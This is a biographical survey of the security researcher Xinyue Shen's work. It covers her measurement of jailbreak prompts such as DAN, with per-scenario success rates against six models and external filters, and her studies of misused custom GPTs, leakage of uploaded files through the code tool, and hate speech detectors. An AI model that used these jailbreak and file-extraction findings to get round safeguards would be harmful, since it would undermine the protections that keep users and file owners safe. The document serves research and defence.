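# Xinyue Shen: a researcher of AI misuse and jailbreak prompts

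## Education, early research and the move to CISPA

Xinyue Shen is a computer security researcher who studies how people misuse artificial intelligence. She is best known as first author of "Do Anything Now", a study of the jailbreak prompts that people shared online in the first year of ChatGPT. She did that work as a doctoral student at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a national research centre in Saarbrücken, Germany. Before ChatGPT came out, she had published on attacks against blockchain applications and on anti-Chinese hostility in online forums.

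Shen's work deals with large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer written requests called prompts. Companies use safeguards, such as extra training or an external filter, to try to stop their models from producing harmful content. A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model give answers that its safeguards should block. Most of Shen's best-known papers are measurement studies, which collect traces of real behaviour at scale and count, group and track them. Security researchers say that such material comes from "the wild", meaning that people produced it for their own purposes and not for an experiment.

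HITB's *Xinyue Shen*, a speaker biography for a 2018 security conference, describes an algorithm engineer in the security department of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, though the slides for the talk give her title as intern. She had earlier worked on knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) in an artificial intelligence lab at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. This is very probably the same person, since the name and employer match those on Shen's 2021 paper about blockchain attacks.

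Machine learning systems that detect intruders raise far more alerts than a security team can read. In their talk, *Solving The Last Mile Problem Between Machine Learning and Security Operations*, Liu and Shen (2018) suggested ways to make the alerts manageable, such as adding up the risk from several weak signals or using a knowledge graph.

The blockchain paper lists two affiliations for her, Alibaba and Indiana University Bloomington. According to a footnote, the student authors did the work while at Indiana. The team retrieved the paper's lists of applications in July 2019, which dates her time there to around that year.

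### Attacks on Ethereum applications

In *Evil Under the Sun* (2021), Liya Su, Shen and colleagues reconstructed how criminals attack applications on Ethereum. Su and Shen contributed equally as first authors, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security, one of the main computer security conferences.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that nobody can edit. Besides payments, it holds smart contracts, small programs that take in and pay out money by fixed rules. A decentralised application is a service, such as a lottery game or an exchange, that runs on these contracts. If someone robs one of these applications, the robbery stays on the ledger for anyone to read, but it is hard to find among more than 350 million transactions. Published reports of an attack tend to name some of the accounts involved and miss others, including those of the people who wrote and tested the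 attack code.

The team started from 42 attacks that blogs, news sites and security companies had reported. The reports named 25 applications, 48 attacker accounts and 77 transactions. The researchers then added every account that had created, called or paid a contract known from an attack, or that had sent money to a known attacker. They also added contracts that attackers had called within a day of a known attack, if the code was nearly identical to that of a known attack contract. This required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.9, calculated by dividing the number of instructions two programs share by the number that appear in either. The 77 transactions grew to 58,555 and the 25 applications to 56, of which 29 had not been reported as victims before.

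The cut-off matters because the rest of the paper depends on this set. At 0.9, all 45 contracts in the set were real attack contracts. When Su and colleagues lowered it to 0.5, they got 126 contracts, of which only 54 were real. They kept 0.9 and accepted that they would miss some attacks, which is sensible for describing how attacks work but less so for counting them.

Next they had to work out what the transactions were for. One transaction can set off a long chain of calls between accounts and contracts, so the team drew each transaction as a graph, with accounts as points and calls as arrows. They then defined a distance between two graphs g1 and g2:

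D(g1, g2) = 0.9 × (fewest edits that turn g1 into g2) + 0.1 × (hours between the two transactions)

An edit adds, removes or swaps a single point or arrow. A standard clustering algorithm used this distance to group transactions that looked alike and happened close together. The researchers labelled the resulting 126 groups by hand.

Quite different kinds of attack followed the same four stages. Attackers first prepare by moving in money for fees and trying out their code on the target. The team found this stage in 85% of the incidents, with 23 transactions on average. In the exploitation stage, attackers carry out the theft, which took an average of 1,394 transactions from six accounts. In the propagation stage, typically three or four days later, they reuse their code on similar applications, and one attack spread to 17 more targets this way. In the completion stage, they withdraw the profit,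 sometimes delete their contracts and pass the money on. Attackers used 168 of the 227 accounts to run attacks, 19 to write or test code and about 40 to handle money.

The preparation stage matters to defenders because attackers tested 36 functions during it and later attacked 79% of them, so an owner who notices the testing has some warning. Owners had few good options after an attack. The owners of 33 of the 56 applications abandoned them, and attackers returned to three of the few that owners patched.

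The team built a tool called DEFIER to look for the pattern in applications that nobody had investigated. It groups an application's transactions by the same distance, sorts each group by time and feeds the sequence to a neural network trained on the labelled attacks. The network assigns the sequence to a stage of attack or marks it as legitimate. Su and colleagues ran DEFIER on 2.3 million transactions from 104 popular applications, and it flagged 476,342 transactions, about a fifth, as part of an attack. The flagged transactions involved 85 of the applications, 75 of which had never been reported as victims. The five that lost the most lost an estimated 28,485 Ether, Ethereum's currency.

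Those totals come from a classifier, and the researchers could check only a sample of its output. They took 4% of the flagged groups for each application, 4,003 groups in all, and found that 3,671 (92%) belonged to attacks. DEFIER had named the right stage for 3,347. The total is therefore probably not far off for these applications, but extending it to Ethereum as a whole would be a mistake, because the team had picked popular applications with large balances, which attract thieves. Of the four attack stages, completion is supported only by the 42 attacks the team began with, because all 476,342 flagged transactions were assigned to the other three (preparation, exploitation and propagation).

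### CISPA and hostility in online communities

Shen was at CISPA by April 2022, when her next paper came out with a CISPA address, and she began her doctorate there that October. The biography for her online seminar *Securing AI Systems Against Real-World Misuse* (2026) names Michael Backes and Yang Zhang as her advisers. Backes was CISPA's director when she arrived. Zhang had been a postdoctoral researcher under Backes in 2017 and 2018 and joined the faculty in 2020, according to CISPA. Shen's later work draws on two interests that Zhang lists and that are seldom combined in one research group: the security of machine learning models, and the spread of hate speech, misinformation and memes.

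Yun Shen, who shares her surname, is a third co-author on many of her papers about chatbots. The four of them wrote, for example, *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), on how customised chatbots leak the files that their makers upload.

In her first CISPA paper, *On Xing Tian and the Perseverance of Anti-China Sentiment Online*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) tracked Sinophobia, or anti-Chinese sentiment, over almost five years. The title refers to a deity of Chinese myth who keeps fighting after losing his head in battle. Earlier studies had covered a few months around the outbreak of COVID-19, so they could not show how much of the hostility predated it.

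The team collected 8.1 billion posts from Reddit and 206 million from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, written between June 2016 and March 2021. About 26 million of the Reddit posts and 2.2 million of the /pol/ posts contained the word "china" or "chinese". The researchers split the period at 4 January 2020, the day the World Health Organization first tweeted about the coronavirus.

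The researchers first used an algorithm to find 13 peaks in the daily share of posts that mentioned China, then read around 2,000 posts from each peak to see what had caused it. In every case people were discussing a news event, though not always one about China. For example, when the United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, users criticized China as a polluter. Peaks lasted longer during the pandemic, with interest in "china" taking eight days to subside, compared with just under three before 2020. The daily share of posts with the word rose from 0.50% to 1.23% on /pol/, but only from 0.18% to 0.22% on Reddit.

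Counting slurs is harder because users keep inventing them. Shen and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. They added the numbers for "china" to those for a known hate word and looked up the ten nearest words, then did the same with "chinese", repeating the process for 15 hate words. This gave 300 candidates, many of them duplicates, and the team picked nine anti-Chinese slurs by hand from the most frequent ones. A contemptuous term for Communist Chinese became 5.2 times as common on /pol/ during the pandemic. General discussion of China also grew, but that does not explain all of the increase. One ethnic slur went from being used 30% as often as "chinese" on /pol/ to 42% as often.

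On Reddit, the same term for Communist Chinese rose by only 40%. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to Reddit's ban on hate speech, which began in June 2020. They may be right, but the ban started five months into the pandemic period, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for the months before and after it. Reddit's users were also milder to begin with.

The next step was to score whole posts with Google's Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how hateful or rude a text is. Among Reddit posts that mentioned China, the share with a very high score for severe toxicity rose from 3.15% to 4.65% during the pandemic. On /pol/, 54% of posts that mentioned China scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for attacking someone's identity, compared with 37% of other posts. The /pol/ comparison is weaker than it looks because the other posts need not mention any nationality, and a post that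 names a group of people is more likely to insult one. A comparison with posts about another country, such as Russia or India, would have better shown whether the attacks were specific to China.

The team also examined whether words had changed meaning. They trained a separate embedding model for each of 57 months and tracked which words moved closer to "china". On /pol/, its neighbours in late 2016 were "taiwan" and "asia". In January 2020 they included "quarantine", "outbreak" and two slurs. On Reddit, "china" also moved closer to pandemic vocabulary, but its neighbours included no slurs. The paper's abstract reports a shift towards slurs without specifying that it was found only on /pol/.

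Finally, a topic model sorted the most toxic posts about China into 20 themes for each site. The pandemic theme grew from about 1% to 11% of these posts on /pol/ and from 1.5% to 8% on Reddit. The share about the Chinese government also grew, by a quarter on /pol/ and by 71% on Reddit, while the share about Asian ethnicity fell on both. As a proportion of these posts, hostility had therefore shifted partly from the people to the state. Reddit's themes also included food, video games and share prices, so some of the abuse appeared in non-political conversations.

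Shen returned to this kind of work as second author of *Games and Beyond* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study of "bullet chats" in livestreams of competitive video gaming. These comments scroll across the screen in time with the video, so they record what viewers typed at a given moment of the match, whereas ordinary comments may come days later. The researchers again ran a topic model on the toxic messages and found, among other things, hate aimed at people for their profession or the region they came from.

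Shen kept much of this method when she began studying prompts. For "Do Anything Now", she and her co-authors again collected posts from Reddit and similar sites, grouped texts that resembled one another and tracked the groups over time. The Ethereum study is also closely related, because people copy jailbreak prompts, adjust them and try them on new targets, as they do with attack contracts. Unlike with hateful posts, researchers can also test prompts by entering them into a model and counting how often it gives the forbidden answer.

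## The "Do Anything Now" study of jailbreak prompts shared online

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting jailbreak prompts for it. The most famous was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Most earlier research had looked at fewer than 100 such prompts from a single source, or had generated new ones by machine. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected the prompts people were sharing and tested how well they worked. They presented the paper in 2024 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The final version covers December 2022 to December 2023.

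### Collecting the prompts

The team drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers (groups of chat rooms) on the messaging platform Discord, three websites for sharing prompts and two public datasets. They mostly let users decide what counted as a jailbreak prompt. They looked for posts that users had tagged with words such as "jailbreak" or "bypass", and included all the prompts from sites and forums devoted to jailbreaking. In total, they collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts. Of these jailbreak prompts, 509 came from websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets.

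The 9% figure depends on the choice of sources, so it does not show how common jailbreaks are among all the prompts people share. The team took only posts tagged as jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT, the largest of the Reddit forums, so all 176 prompts from there are jailbreak prompts. On FlowGPT, a website where people post prompts of every kind, 405 of the 8,754 prompts were jailbreaks, or just under 5%.

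A tag also records only what the person who posted the prompt thought of it. As a check, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreak prompts and 200 of the others. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925. Kappa corrects for the fact that people who guess will sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. With two labels used about equally often, chance agreement is around 50%, so a kappa of 0.925 means any two labellers agreed on about 96% of the prompts. People can evidently recognise a jailbreak prompt. The paper doesn't report how often the users' tags were right, although the team could have calculated this from the same 400 labels.

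The sample also leaves out prompts shared in private. The team found the Discord servers it studied through a public directory, and more guarded groups are unlikely to list themselves there. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, where they might attract attention. One set of prompts took 142 days to move from Discord to Reddit.

### Who shared them, and where

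Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 (79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. However, 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine each. The busiest account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved on to newer models such as GPT-4 as they came out. Someone who used different names on Reddit and Discord would count as two accounts.

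Many of the prompts are edited copies of one another. The researchers compared them using Levenshtein distance, the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if their similarity on this measure was above 0.5, then ran an algorithm that looks for clusters with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which the researchers call "communities". Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 groups, so the choice of algorithm made little difference, and the 0.5 cut-off probably matters more.

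About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The original DAN prompt and its close variants first appeared in the data on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October.

Over the year, people moved from sharing jailbreak prompts on Reddit and Discord to sharing them on websites. Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62% of the prompts each month until August 2023, but from September websites accounted for more than 75%. Shen and colleagues link this shift to a new practice of combining a jailbreak prompt with a model and offering them as a ready-made service.

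The shift to websites was a shift to one site, FlowGPT, which by September was the only one of the three still adding prompts to the data. Three of the six Discord servers contributed nothing after September. Because the team had fixed its list of servers before it began collecting, the data would show a decline on Discord even if users had simply moved to a new server there.

### Testing the prompts on six models

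To find out whether the prompts worked, the team took 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited at the time, which they call forbidden scenarios. These range from fraud and malware to legal advice. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each, and the researchers checked that they were relevant. They then chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined every question with every prompt and repeated each combination five times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time:

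13 scenarios × 30 questions × 11 groups × 5 prompts × 5 repeats = 107,250 samples

This set contains only 390 different questions, though Shen and colleagues describe it as the largest of its kind. It repeats those questions, which makes the measured rates more precise but doesn't cover more kinds of harm.

The team tested all 107,250 samples on six models. These were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (then the standard model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and three smaller models that anyone could download, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model answered the forbidden question. A response that only described the topic counted as a failed attempt. For comparison, the team also asked the models each question without a jailbreak prompt.

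On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 0.410 without a jailbreak prompt and 0.685 with one. The average hides large differences between scenarios:

| Scenario | No jailbreak prompt | Average of 55 jailbreak prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.007 | 0.632 | +0.625 |
| Illegal activity | 0.053 | 0.517 | +0.464 |
| Malware | 0.087 | 0.640 | +0.553 |
| Physical harm | 0.113 | 0.603 | +0.490 |
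| Hate speech | 0.133 | 0.587 | +0.454 |
| Privacy violation | 0.133 | 0.600 | +0.467 |
| Government decisions | 0.347 | 0.706 | +0.359 |
| Economic harm | 0.547 | 0.750 | +0.203 |
| Health consultation | 0.600 | 0.616 | +0.016 |
| Pornography | 0.767 | 0.838 | +0.071 |
| Legal opinion | 0.780 | 0.779 | −0.001 |
| Financial advice | 0.800 | 0.746 | −0.054 |
| Political lobbying | 0.967 | 0.896 | −0.071 |

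Across all six models, the highest rates were for political lobbying (0.855), legal opinion (0.794) and pornography (0.761). Shen and colleagues call lobbying the scenario most vulnerable to jailbreaking, but this is misleading because there was hardly any safeguard to get around. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak. One lobbying question asks for a series of campaign emails, and one legal question asks how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax. OpenAI's policy ruled out such uses, but the answers seem unlikely to do much harm. GPT-3.5 even refused to write the campaign emails when a jailbreak prompt had given it a role that did not fit the task.

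The first six rows of the table are better evidence because the harm in those scenarios is much clearer. GPT-3.5 answered about 9% of those questions without a jailbreak prompt and 60% with one, so leaving out the disputable scenarios strengthens the study's main result.

With jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the same average, 0.685. PaLM 2 had the lowest, at 0.555, but it had already scored 0.528 without them. Dolly answered 86% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt. Its maker, Databricks, had not trained it on human feedback, a common way of teaching models to refuse.

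Five prompts had success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, far above the average, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. These prompts matter more than the average success rate because an attacker needs only one that works and could copy it from a public page.

Since the 55 prompts came from the largest groups, the team also tested 129 prompts from the other groups on GPT-3.5. Their average success rate was 0.644, only slightly lower. About 12% of them had a rate above 0.95, compared with 27% of the prompts from the large groups. This difference gives some support to the researchers' suggestion that prompts spread because they work. Still, a company that blocked only the famous prompts would have missed some of the strongest ones.

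The team also tested GPT-3.5 with three external filters: OpenAI's moderation tool, OpenChatKit's moderation model and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails. The filters reduced the average success rate by just 0.091, 0.030 and 0.019, respectively. OpenAI's tool did much better against the most effective prompt, cutting its success rate from 0.994 to 0.563.

Oddly, that tool made its largest cuts in health, legal and financial advice. It screens for content such as violence, sex, hate and harassment, and it had blocked none of the advice that GPT-3.5 gave without a jailbreak prompt. Some of the strongest jailbreak prompts make the model swear at the user, so the tool was probably reacting to the swearing rather than the advice.

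An update to GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023 blocked most of the prompts, but this protection proved brittle.

### Scoring the answers

Testing six models produced more than 640,000 responses, far too many to read, so Shen and colleagues had ChatGLM, one of the six, judge whether each response answered the question. They first showed it 15 labelled examples. On 400 hand-labelled responses, ChatGLM was right 89.8% of the time. The precision (0.909) and recall (0.924) in the paper imply that its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, so that it overcounted successes by less than 2%. The bigger problem is that a response can answer a question and still be incomplete or wrong.

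Three of Shen's co-authors, Backes, Yun Shen and Zhang, later worked on this problem without her. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, had a model split each forbidden question into at most five parts and give each part a weight for its importance. The weights add up to 1. A model then scores how well the response answers each part, from 0 to 1, and the total is the weighted sum:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

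A total score of 0.25 or less counts as a failure, 0.75 or more as a success, and anything in between as a partial success. In one example, the question was how to make a bomb, and the response listed baking ingredients and made a few vague remarks about assembly. It scored 0 for materials (weight 0.35), 0.25 for assembly (weight 0.45) and 0 for detonation (weight 0.20), so it failed with a total of 0.1125. A judge that checks only whether an answer is confident and well organised might have passed it.

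Chu and colleagues rescored five known attacks with JADES, and most of the success rates fell. The attack closest to Shen's study used prompts from JailbreakChat, a website that was also one of her sources. On Vicuna, these prompts had a success rate of 0.90 under an existing benchmark's scoring method and 0.63 under JADES. Full successes made up only 0.05 of that 0.63. The 0.05 is probably too low, because JADES downgraded 41% of the responses that human labellers had called fully successful.

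Many of the answers Shen counted as successes were probably of limited use to an attacker. But it would be wrong to take 30% off her results, because Chu and colleagues used different questions and compared JADES with a scoring method that was not hers.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score jailbreak attempts. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), JADES agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time, more often than the other evaluators but less than the 98.5% its developers had reported on the same dataset. The scoring method can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 96.0% for one type of attack when they searched the responses for keywords, and 2.7% when a model judged them by stricter rules.

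Scoring can also undercount successful attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a test of a simple judging prompt "used in DAN", probably the one from Shen's study, in which the prompt missed every successful attack in the test data. The data exclude plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge.

Shen also co-authored *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 kinds of attack on nine models using the same 160 questions. *JailbreakRadar* found that some of the automated attacks with high success rates were easy for defences to stop.

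### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

The models Shen and colleagues tested are long out of date, and so are the jailbreak success rates they measured. Several companies have since added layers of protection, including separate systems that monitor conversations as they happen. They also patch widely shared prompts, so Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well.

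Known jailbreaks still have some effect. In October 2025, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released a test that uses publicly known attacks. All 39 models tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own experts attack models before and after release. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested, though doing so had become much harder on the best-defended systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI found much less progress for some other models and for other kinds of misuse. Safeguards were especially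 weak on models that anyone can download, because users can cheaply remove them and the developer cannot patch users' copies.

Timm and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI found a similar spread in July 2026. They tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by experts, built mostly from ideas in papers, code repositories and online forums. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded with more than 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. With random attacks, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists, finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

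On GPT-3.5 in 2023, 37 of Shen's 55 prompts had success rates above 0.80, and anyone could copy them for free. The comparison with FAR.AI's results is rough, because Shen's average includes lobbying and legal advice, while FAR.AI tested only requests related to weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack of that kind that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

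## Studies of custom chatbots, generated hate speech and AI text online

OpenAI soon had a much larger marketplace for ready-made chatbots than FlowGPT. In November 2023 it introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure with instructions, files or tools. Users made more than three million of them in two months. In January 2024 the company opened the GPT Store, where builders can publish their GPTs. Some that broke OpenAI's rules appeared there within two days.

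Shen was first author of three papers, two about the store for custom chatbots and one that tested hate speech detectors. She also helped estimate how much social media text is AI-generated. All four papers appeared at conferences in 2025.

### Misused custom GPTs

OpenAI screens custom GPTs with automated checks and human reviewers. An earlier group of researchers manually reviewed 1,000 GPTs and found eight cases of misuse that had got past this screening. In *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen and colleagues tried to cover the whole GPT store.

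The store's home page shows only about 200 GPTs, so the team searched for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the resulting listings. They repeated this every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. Searching in English probably missed more of the GPTs in other languages.

The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each GPT's risk from 0 to 1 in 11 forbidden scenarios, based on its name, description and suggested opening questions. Most of the scenarios came from "Do Anything Now". The team dropped legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's rules on them had become unclear, and this also removed some of the most disputable cases. Two researchers reviewed the 3,166 GPTs that scored at least 0.70 and kept the 2,051 that both considered misused.

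The figure of 2,051 misused GPTs, or 0.27% of the collection, is best read as a minimum. The team chose the 0.70 cut-off by labelling 459 GPTs with scores of 0.5 or more. About one in five of those between 0.5 and 0.7 were misused, so the cut-off left out real cases, possibly many if a lot of GPTs scored in that range. The earlier manual review had found a higher rate of 0.8%.

The table shows how many misused GPTs fell into each scenario (some fell into more than one) and how often they answered when the team sent them the opening questions their builders had suggested. Built-in tools are those OpenAI supplies, such as web browsing and image generation.

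| Scenario | Misused GPTs | Answered, no tools | Answered, built-in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 77% | 82% |
| Fraud | 544 | 59% | 72% |
| Economic harm | 338 | 77% | 92% |
| Pornography | 174 | 78% | 79% |
| Physical harm | 156 | 73% | 76% |
| Malware | 148 | 84% | 90% |
| Hate speech | 123 | 46% | 47% |
| Privacy violation | 50 | 58% | 67% |
| Political lobbying | 26 | 82% | 81% |
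| Government decisions | 8 | 94% | – |

Some of the categories include milder uses than their names suggest. Many of the GPTs under economic harm gave betting tips, and many under fraud rewrote AI text so that detectors would not recognise it. In four hours, one builder published 97 GPTs for evading detectors. The most popular misused GPT was also for evading detectors and had about 300,000 conversations, roughly 40% of the total for all 2,051 misused GPTs.

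Of the 1,634 people who built misused GPTs, 92% made only one, a pattern similar to that of jailbreak prompts. They didn't need much technical skill, since about three-quarters of the test conversations used no tools, only the builder's written instructions. One GPT that explained how to cross borders illegally used a version of the DAN prompt.

In the paper's abstract, Shen and colleagues stress that GPTs connected to outside services answered more often, at a rate of 100% for illegal activity compared with 77% for GPTs without tools. The evidence is thin because only 49 of 4,579 test conversations used outside services without built-in tools. For economic harm, these GPTs answered less often than the others, which the team attributed to failed connections. It is also unclear how much the builders' changes mattered, because the team reported no overall answer rate for ordinary ChatGPT, which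 might have answered many of the same questions.

The main limit of this method is that it would miss a GPT whose listing looks innocent. To catch some of these, the researchers checked the web addresses in the listings with VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 92 security vendors, and counted an address as malicious if at least four vendors did. They found 50 malicious addresses on 446 GPTs, mostly used for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) or spreading malware. One builder had made 21 GPTs that promoted a trading platform and linked to a harmless-looking site, which sent visitors on to a phishing page. The study did not count GPTs that hide their purpose and contain no suspicious link. Finding them would have meant talking to every GPT in the store, which would have taken four to six years under OpenAI's message limits.

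The team reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. By 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest removal in the team's data, and others disappeared in later rounds. Many had been online for months, so OpenAI could evidently act quickly once it received a list. The team reported another 247 in November. Five builders put up replacements for removed GPTs, including one who republished "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" as "Vortex GPT" within days.

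Shen and colleagues recommended that OpenAI use a similar scoring system to pick out GPTs for human review, scan links and where they redirect, and track builders who repeatedly break the rules.

### Files uploaded to custom GPTs

About a quarter of custom GPTs contain files, such as textbooks or company documents, that their builders uploaded for the chatbot to consult. Earlier researchers had shown that prompts could get a GPT to reveal these files. However, they often treated a list of file names from the chatbot as proof of a leak, although ChatGPT's answers are sometimes made up. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen and three co-authors also examined the data that OpenAI's servers sent to a user's browser, which let them check the chatbot's answers.

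They reused the listings of 651,022 GPTs from one GPTracker round in July 2024. They also conversed with 1,466 GPTs, drawn from the 1,000 most popular and 500 picked at random, and recorded 11,820 of the internal messages exchanged.

The researchers found five routes by which information leaked:

- The store's listings gave the number and types of a GPT's files, which the page did not need.
- The messages that start a conversation included file names and sizes.
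- When a GPT searched its files, the messages could contain their text. This affected 55% of the files in the GPTs tested.
- The isolated environment in which a GPT runs code could give users the original files.
- The chatbot could reveal details in its answers, though some of these might be invented.

The code environment was the most serious weakness. The team tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs with files and obtained the original files from 284 of the 296 that had the code tool switched on, but from none of the 154 that had it off. Overall, 63% of the sample leaked complete files. If the sample was representative, nearly 100,000 GPTs in the store would have leaked them too.

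The team examined 566 of the leaked files and judged 163 (28.80%) to be copyrighted. They included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal documents from a listed company worth about $400 million, and training material for exams that cost more than $2,000. The percentage may not hold for all uploaded files. The victims can be companies that lose control of documents they uploaded themselves, or copyright holders whose textbooks were uploaded by someone else. In the second case, the builder who uploaded the textbook may have been infringing copyright before anything leaked.

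Shen and colleagues advised builders to switch off tools they do not need and to add instructions telling the GPT to protect its files. Given the 284 to 0 result, the first seems much stronger. Instructions can't stop OpenAI's servers from sending file details to the browser. To prevent this, the researchers advised platforms to redesign the interfaces through which they send data. They told OpenAI about the weaknesses, and the company acknowledged the report. They also applied their method to FlowGPT and Poe, another chatbot platform.

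### Hate speech detectors and text from LLMs

AI companies use hate speech detectors to clean training data and to check what their models write. Developers trained most of these detectors on human-written posts, so it was unclear how well they would work on text from LLMs. GPT-4chan had already shown the possible scale of the problem. The model was trained on posts from /pol/, a 4chan board that Shen had studied in 2022, and bots using it posted 15,000 messages there in one day, around 10% of all posts on the board.

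Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, built a test set with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. They asked each model for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, with no jailbreak prompt and with each of two:

6 prompts × 34 groups × 3 repeats × 6 models × 3 settings = 11,016 samples

At least two of three researchers labelled each sample, and the third settled disagreements. They removed 3,178 samples in which the model declined to answer, leaving 7,838. Of these, 3,641 were hateful, and jailbroken models wrote 3,301 (91%) of the hateful samples.

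The team ran eight detectors on the samples, including Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and several that anyone can download. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated the same score for text that was not hateful and averaged the two. A perfect detector scores 1. TweetHate, an open-source detector, scored highest at 0.864, followed by OpenAI's tool at 0.852. Perspective scored 0.821.

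The scores were much lower on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older GPT-3.5. Perspective's score fell from 0.878 to 0.621, and OpenAI's own tool scored 0.658 on GPT-4 text. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors need regular updates because they become less effective as models advance.

Perspective's drop in performance on GPT-4's text came entirely from false alarms. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective correctly passed only 46% of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's. Combined with the number of samples from each model, these figures imply that Perspective caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful text, a slightly higher share than for GPT-3.5. A website using Perspective would have removed many harmless posts that contained swear words, and a company using it to test GPT-4 would have overestimated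 how hateful the model was.

The main limitation is that the samples came from a handful of simple prompts, mostly given to models that are now several generations old. Someone running a real campaign would choose their words more carefully. The team also simulated hate campaigns in which an attacker altered generated text to avoid detection, and found the detectors easy to evade.

### AI text on social media

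Shen was the third of eight authors on *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a study led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in Guangzhou. The team collected about 2.4 million posts dating from January 2022 onward: 1.17 million Medium articles, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments. They compared 14 detectors of AI text on a test set that included text from 12 LLMs, then labeled the posts with the best one, which was right 97.9% of the time.

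The share labelled as AI text began to climb in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. By October 2024 it had risen from 1.77% to 37.03% on Medium and from 2.06% to 38.95% on Quora. On Reddit it rose only from 1.31% to 2.45%, although the Reddit data stop in July 2024.

These are shares of posts that a detector labelled as AI text, and a detector makes errors in both directions. It flags some human writing, at a rate called the false positive rate, and it misses some AI text. If both error rates are known, the true share can be estimated:

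true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI text that the detector catches. On human writing from Medium, the detector had a false positive rate of 1.82%, about the same as the 1.77% it flagged in January 2022. The starting figure is therefore probably almost all error, as one would expect ten months before ChatGPT. With a detection rate of 98%, in line with the detector's test results, the final figure for Medium hardly changes:

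(37.03 − 1.82) / (98 − 1.82) = 36.6%

On Reddit, the false positive rate was 1.70%, and the same calculation reduces the estimated share of AI-written comments from 2.45% to 0.8%. People may have written about two-thirds of the Reddit comments flagged at the end of the period. The January 2022 figure of 1.31% suggests that the false positive rate on these comments was slightly lower, which would put the true share at 1.2%. With either estimate, the gap between Medium and Reddit is real and wider than in the published figures.

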